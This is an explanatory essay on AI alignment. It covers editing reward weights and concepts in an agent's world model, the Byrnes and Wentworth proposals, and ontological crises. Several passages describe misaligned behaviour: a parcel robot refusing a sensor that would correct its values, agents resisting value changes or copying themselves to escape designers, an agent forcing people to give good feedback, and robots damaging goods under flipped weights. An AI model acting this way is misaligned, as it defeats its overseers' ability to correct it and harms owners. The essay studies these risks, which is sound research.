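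Even clear labels can mislead if features vary together. Suppose a robot detects damage with a microphone and a camera, and both give the same reading in every test. Then the weights (−3, 0), (0, −3) and (−10, 7) on the microphone and camera readings produce identical scores. The tests can't distinguish these pairs, even though the first looks sensible and the last looks alarming. If the robot later tears a sack of flour and only the camera detects the damage, one unit of damage scores 0, −3 or +7 respectively, so a robot with the last pair would tear sacks on purpose.

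Weights inferred from demonstrations are ambiguous, and this has the same effect on anyone who reads them. Inverse reward design handles the ambiguity by continuing to consider all the pairs. In the two-sensor test, the cautious robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

### Quick correction and quick misuse

An owner who discovers a mistake can correct a weight in seconds, but anyone else with access can change it just as quickly. If somebody changes the damage weight from −3 to 3, the robot works fast in both rooms for a score of 15.2, without any new training. Abbeel and Ng's simulated driver similarly learned to hit other cars as easily as it learned to avoid them.

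Barreto and colleagues proved a performance guarantee for weights near the trained ones, and it holds equally for harmful goals. Training the agent only on harmless goals offers little protection. For example, even if the parcel robot has stored only the careful policy, it chooses the most destructive of its four plans when it uses generalised policy improvement with a damage weight of 3.

Leaving out the damage feature would stop people from rewarding damage, but it would also stop the owner from penalising it. Protection therefore has to come from controlling who can change the weights, the limits on totals and the code that applies them. A check like the inequalities above can catch an accidental change of sign before the robot sets out, provided the person who made the change can't alter the check.

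### Whether behaviour follows the weights

An agent that computes w·ψ each time it acts will respond to edits to w. Many agents don't work this way. For example, a language model trained with a reward model produces text without using the reward model's weights. Editing those weights after training changes the reward scores, but the language model stays the same until someone trains it again. The weights show what training rewarded, but the language model may have learned something else that scored equally well.

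As with linear probes, being able to read a quantity inside a system doesn't show that the system uses it to choose actions. An owner can test this by changing a weight and checking whether the behaviour changes as the forecasts predict. The owner can also compare forecast totals with actual ones, but somebody has to measure the actual totals independently. If a robot's damage reading is stuck at zero, its forecasts and reports will both show no damage even when it breaks goods.

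## Can designers set a capable agent's values by weighting a concept in its world model?

Nobody can write down a feature for a good human life the way the owner of a parcel robot can write down one for damage. In 2023 Steven Byrnes proposed using a feature the agent has learned instead. An agent that learns from human language has to work out what people mean by "human flourishing" to predict what they say. Designers could then find that concept in its world model and give it a very large weight.

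The proposal concerns agents that don't exist yet. Byrnes thinks researchers may one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most tasks, using learning algorithms like the brain's. Such an agent would have a world model that produces thoughts and plans, and a separate value function that scores them. Byrnes thinks the proposal would apply to some extent to any agent built this way, but hardly at all to very different designs.

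Byrnes illustrates the idea with someone who hears the person they most admire say that the moon is wonderful, and takes it to heart. They spend more time looking at the moon, collect moon-themed cards, perhaps volunteer for a flight there, and would oppose a villain planning to blow it up. Only one value has changed, but it affects every thought that involves the moon, because Byrnes takes the value of a thought to be roughly a weighted sum over its parts.

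### The 2023 plan

1. Train the agent for ability alone until it understands people well enough to have the concept. Designers can make this stage safer by isolating the agent, or by letting it only watch and predict at first.
2. Find the pattern of activity that stands for flourishing, for example by recording what is active when someone in a video says the words.
3. Check the candidate by studying when it is active and what it connects to.
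4. Edit the value function so that this pattern gets a very high value.
5. Let the agent's other values decay, while its ordinary learning algorithm gives new value to whatever helps people flourish.

Setting every other value to zero would be simpler. An all-knowing agent could manage with a single value, because it could always work out that charging its battery would eventually help people flourish. A real agent can't trace every action back to its final purpose. Byrnes thinks the brain stores the results of such reasoning, so that a to-do list acquires some value of its own if it repeatedly helps with something a person values.

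Nothing in the agent marks these acquired values as mere means, so on reflection it might pursue them at the expense of flourishing. Byrnes expects a means to end up with less value than the end it serves, so flourishing should remain the agent's strongest value. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) adds a safeguard in which designers would change the learning algorithm so that the value of flourishing can't fade and no other value can grow to match it.

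Designers have to make the edit after the agent understands flourishing but before it is willing and able to resist them or copy itself elsewhere. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between these two points.

Besides his example of flourishing, he considered making the agent value being helpful and open to correction. To find that pattern, designers would have to identify a moment when the agent is sincerely helpful, but an agent that is only pretending behaves the same way. Helpfulness is also hard to define. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) points out that people's goals are partly undetermined and easy to change, which makes it hard to distinguish advice from manipulation.

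Byrnes called the plan mediocre. He didn't know whether it would lead to a good future, though he had no strong reason to think it wouldn't. The agent might, for instance, stop people from changing themselves in ways that don't fit its concept of a human. Its motives would also be unlike those of any person or animal, so experience is little help in predicting what else could go wrong.

### Redirecting a search

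John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had made a similar proposal a year earlier. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) assumes that a trained system will contain a concept worth aiming at, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that looks for ways to reach whatever goal it is given. Designers would locate both and make the concept the target of the search.

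The two proposals differ in what designers have to find. Byrnes expects programmers to build the value function as a separate part, so they would know where to put the weight. Wentworth expects a single learned structure that mixes beliefs and goals, so designers would have to find the search process as well as the concept. He also thinks they would probably have to compose the target from several of the system's concepts and repeat the edit during training, while the search process is still forming. He would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

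Critics commenting on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that trained systems contain such a search. A system can examine only a limited number of plans, so most of its skill may lie in which plans it generates, and that skill may suit only one goal. The chess program Stockfish does search, but its rules of thumb and tables of solved endgames are all about winning, so they would be useless if someone redirected it to have as many pawns as possible.

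Wentworth replied that a general search can make its own rules of thumb by solving an easier version of the problem. For example, ignoring a maze's walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, a rough guide that works for any exit. He also pointed to people, such as a colleague who in two years had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and organised April Fools' jokes. One critic accepted that an AI system could be built this way, but still expected real systems to depend more on skills specific to their training.

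With successor features, the parcel robot can act on any new weights immediately, but its performance guarantee weakens the further those weights are from the ones it has practised. An agent redirected towards flourishing might likewise pursue it less competently than it pursued its old goal.

### Evidence from experiments

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) tested redirection in a small network that moves a mouse through mazes towards cheese. Eleven of the network's internal channels tracked the cheese's position, and the researchers could partly control where the mouse went by changing them. However, the target was only a place in a maze, and the network also pursued other goals in some situations.

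Gilg and colleagues came closer to editing values when they steered a language model's choices between tasks. But the direction they used represents whatever the model's current persona prefers, so their result doesn't show that designers can attach value to a concept of their choice. Zhang and colleagues reweighted particular concepts, but in a reward model, which doesn't plan.

None of these experiments made a concept the dominant value of an agent that plans far ahead and keeps learning. So they don't test whether useful habits regain their value after the old values decay, or whether the concept keeps its meaning as the agent learns more. Nobody can test the whole plan until someone builds the kind of agent Byrnes describes.

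### Finding the concept and not the words

Designers who record what is active in an agent's world model when someone says "human flourishing" may pick out the wrong pattern. Suppose the model has one unit that is active when someone says the words and another that is active when people's lives go well. The designers take each unit's average activity in clips where someone says the words, subtract its average in other clips, and use the difference as the unit's weight in the agent's values. If lives go well in 60% of the clips with the words and 50% of the others, the weights are 1 for the first unit and 0.1 for the second. The agent then gains ten times as much from getting people to say the words as from making their lives go well.

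Better clips would fix this example. If designers sort the clips by whether lives go well and make the words equally common in both groups, the first unit cancels out and the difference is (0, 1). But a real world model contains many quantities, and designers can balance only those they think of. Byrnes mentions another candidate, the concept of someone saying the words *in a video*. The agent also has to learn that the real world is real and videos are not, which might require training it in a robot body.

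His answer is the checks in step 3. They have to include kinds of cases that the designers didn't use to find the pattern, because a pattern that works on familiar kinds can fail on a new one, as Ying and colleagues' truth probes did.

### Human values may refer to things that don't exist

Even if designers find the agent's concept of flourishing, it may not be what people value. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, which a mind infers but doesn't observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People care about the true values of these variables, not only their own estimates. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out.

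Suppose an AI system shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank worlds low when the pictures show mass graves in the news, but overlook a genocide that none of the pictures shows. The system may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead doesn't solve the problem. People can't foresee all the consequences of an action, and their world models may not include some actions at all, just as premodern people had no concept of genetic engineering.

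Some latent variables also have no counterpart in the world. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts, for example, wants actual ghosts to be happy. An AI system that uses this person's world model will make bad predictions, but an accurate model won't contain the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth uses the term "pointers problem" for the problem of working out what such variables refer to, and in 2020 he considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

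He also gives grounds for hope, because even an alien mind could notice that examining one tree reveals something about other trees. "Tree" is therefore a useful concept for any mind that wants to predict the Earth. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) uses a gas as another example. Its chaotic motion soon wipes out almost all information about its earlier state except a few quantities such as its energy, so energy is a good concept for any mind studying gases.

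Byrnes's plan doesn't require flourishing to be a concept of that kind, and it may not be. The agent has to predict people who talk about flourishing, so it will form some concept of what they mean, just as it will form a concept of ghosts. Designers will then have a concept to weight, but it may not match what people would care about if they understood the world as well as the agent does.

Byrnes adds that the state of the world can affect which concepts are natural, and a powerful agent can change the state of the world. To judge a new technology, the agent has to evaluate a future in which people already use it, and different concepts may be natural in that future. Designers could look for a concept that stays precise in every future the agent might create, is safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and is useful for protecting society from other dangerous AI systems, but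 Byrnes knows of none.

### When better understanding breaks the concept

An agent's values can also lose their meaning as the agent learns. Suppose its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature through the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell which states meet its goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis and proposed a way to translate values from an old world model to a new one.

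His method applies to models with a finite number of states. Let U(s) be the value of state s in the old model, and let G(s|s′) be the probability of translating the new state s′ as s. The value of a new state is then the average

U′(s′) = Σ G(s|s′) U(s), summed over all old states s.

To find G, de Blanc also uses a map H from the old states to the new ones, and chooses the pair that best allows each model to stand in for the other. Suppose the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree on what the agent will sense. Write Tₐ for the old model's transition probabilities under action a and S for its sensory predictions, with T′ₐ and S′ for the new model's. The method minimises

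Σₐ [D(T′ₐ ‖ H Tₐ G) + D(Tₐ ‖ G T′ₐ H)] + D(S′ ‖ S G) + D(S ‖ S′ H),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the method matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle place with the old second or third place with about equal probability. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1, and every other place had a value of 0. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place instead, the same matching would have given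 the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It is too slow for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Every new value is an average of old ones, so the agent can't judge any discovery to be better or worse than everything it already knew. The quantity the method minimises also doesn't include the utility function U, so a translation can fit well overall but poorly for the few states that matter most.

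Flourishing is a looser concept than a place in a corridor. Byrnes describes it as a bundle of associations that usually, but not always, go together. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith fits some of our associations with helping a person and conflicts with others. New technology could create stranger cases. A human would think the case over and consult their social instincts. Byrnes says an AGI's response would depend on its code. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones that start with no value, and become indifferent to what it used to care about. De Blanc's averaging would at least transfer some of the old value to the new concepts.

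In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes warns that people are likely to underestimate this problem. To us, "flourishing" partly means "good", so we use our whole moral judgement when we ask whether a strange future counts as flourishing. That is why the concept seems to work in new cases. An agent that matches situations against a learned pattern doesn't have that judgement.

Current language models do give sensible answers about strange futures. Byrnes replies that their training data includes a lot of science fiction, along with people's reactions to it, so these futures aren't really new to them. One reader of the post disagreed with him about where moral judgement comes from, arguing that people lived alongside slavery for most of history with little objection, which suggests that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, and that an AI system can learn both.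 If that is right, an agent could extend the concept much as people do, provided that what it learns about morality affects its values as well as its predictions.

### Thinking about flourishing without causing it

A reader objected to Byrnes's account of motivation that vividly imagining a cake probably activates the concept of eating cake more strongly than looking up a cash machine on the way to the shop does, even though only the trip to the cash machine leads to cake. If thoughts get their value from the concepts they activate, an agent that values flourishing might daydream about it and never act.

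Byrnes answers that people can tell a workable plan from a fantasy, so some signal in the brain must distinguish them. Early in life, the brain's learning algorithm starts to assign more value to plans than to fantasies because this signal helps predict good outcomes. Fantasies keep some value because they sometimes lead to plans.

An agent with edited values might lose this preference for workable plans, because its designers let its old values decay and what it has learned about plans and fantasies could decay with them. A fixed bonus for workable plans wouldn't restore the preference, because the agent would get the same bonus for workable plans that have nothing to do with flourishing. The signal that a plan is workable has to multiply the value of the concept, which makes it an interaction in the sense used earlier for values that aren't weighted sums.

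Plans to destroy something also activate the concept of it. Byrnes, who is still unsure of the details, suggests that the brain scores the change in activation over the course of the thought, by something like temporal-difference learning. If flourishing has a weight of 10, a plan that raises its activation from 0.4 to 0.7 is worth 3, and one that lowers it from 0.4 to 0 is worth −4.

### Would the agent protect its own values?

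Byrnes argues that an agent that values human flourishing wouldn't change itself to regard hydrogen as flourishing, even though it could. It would judge any plan to change itself by its current values, and by those values a universe full of hydrogen contains no flourishing. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't respond to a threat against it by taping a paper disc to the ceiling and making themselves believe that the disc was the moon.

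One reader objected that people do this all the time. If someone's only idea of the moon is a white disc in the sky, a paper disc satisfies it. They will also use that idea to judge any better one, which will look like a loss because a distant rock is much harder to protect. The argument therefore supports keeping a mistaken concept as well as a correct one.

Suppose the parcel robot detects damage only by the sound of breaking glass, and room 2 contains sacks of flour. Fast work tears them silently, doing 2 units of damage. The robot works fast in both rooms and counts 9.2 points, while its owner gets 3.2. The owner offers it a camera, with which it would notice the torn sacks, slow down in room 2 and score 7.3, which is 4.1 points better for the owner. But if the robot evaluates the offer by its present damage reading, it expects its score to drop from 9.2 to 7.3 for no benefit, so it refuses.

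Byrnes attributes the mistake here to the designers, who gave value to the wrong concept. Designers should want an agent to resist changes to its values if those values are good, and to accept changes if they are bad. He expects agents to resist by default either way, much as a campaigner who is making progress towards nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. An agent could avoid experiences that might change its values, as people avoid a first cigarette, or it could reduce its own learning rate.

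An agent won't necessarily resist changes to its desires. People often welcome changes in what they want as they get older, and an agent could also have desires that make it open to change. But Byrnes's plan does nothing to create such desires, so if the designers choose the wrong pattern in step 2, they may not be able to correct it later.

### Are values in the world model or applied to it?

The robot refuses the camera because it values its damage reading. If it instead valued the absence of damage and treated the reading as evidence, it would have a reason to accept. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that fast work tears the sacks. Working fast in both rooms then has an average value of 6.2, so without a camera the robot works carefully in room 2 and expects 7.3. If it can use the camera to find out on a test sack whether fast work tears them, it expects 9.2 if the sack holds and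 7.3 if it tears, an average of 8.25.

Wentworth and Byrnes have debated whether values work like this. Wentworth holds that the mind models where its rewards come from, and that its values are a latent variable in this model. Because the model can include other causes of reward, someone can believe that heroin would produce a lot of reward and that this reward has nothing to do with what they value.

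Byrnes holds that the value function is separate from the world model and acts on it. He places the world model in the cortex and the value function in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. A person can also have a model of their own values, but it is not the value function, just as their mental image of their arm is not the arm. He asked Wentworth how one variable in a learned model would come to control decisions, and what would happen if the model contained no suitable variable. Wentworth was unsure, but guessed that much of the structure is built into the brain. He did change his mind about what directly controls people's actions. He now thinks it must be something other than their estimate of their values, because people sometimes do things that they can see, at the time, go against those values.

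If Byrnes is right about how such agents will work, designers have a definite place to make their edit, but the agent may treat the chosen concept as final. An agent like the one Wentworth describes could discover that its idea of flourishing was mistaken and correct it. But it might also dismiss the designers' edit as interference that is no evidence of its values, as a person might dismiss a desire caused by heroin.

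### What Byrnes proposes now

Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023, mainly because an agent's concepts change as it learns. He now presents this problem as one side of a dilemma. If an agent keeps adjusting its values to match a reward function, it will eventually exploit the function's errors, for example by forcing people to give it good feedback. If it stops adjusting them, its values depend on concepts whose meaning shifts. The 2023 plan relies almost entirely on the second approach. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) leans towards the first, partly because people already live that way.

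Byrnes's current proposal starts with a reward function modeled on human social instincts. The agent would get reward when it thinks that people it cares about feel good, and when it thinks they approve of it. He would leave out spite as far as possible. He fears that wanting people to feel good could, on its own, lead an agent to keep everyone on heroin drips. The wish for approval can counteract this, because in people it develops into pride in being honest and considerate. The agent would also dislike being confused, which Byrnes hopes would grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth.

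The agent's job would be to work out how the world can protect itself from a dangerous superintelligence, and to discuss the options with people instead of acting on its own. Byrnes prefers this proposal to every alternative, but he expects it to fail too. For instance, people might not believe the agent's conclusions even if they were right.

Designers would still have to find concepts in a world model, because the reward function has to detect when the agent is thinking about someone's feelings. Byrnes leans towards letting the agent form concepts of human emotions by watching people, and then having designers find and label those concepts. The labels could be wrong or go out of date, as with flourishing. The agent might also apply the concepts to teddy bears, or fail to apply them to some people.

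Because the agent only gives advice, it would do much of its work before new technology transforms the world, so its concepts would have to hold up through fewer major changes. But Byrnes thinks careful philosophical reasoning can overturn an agent's concepts even if the world hasn't changed.
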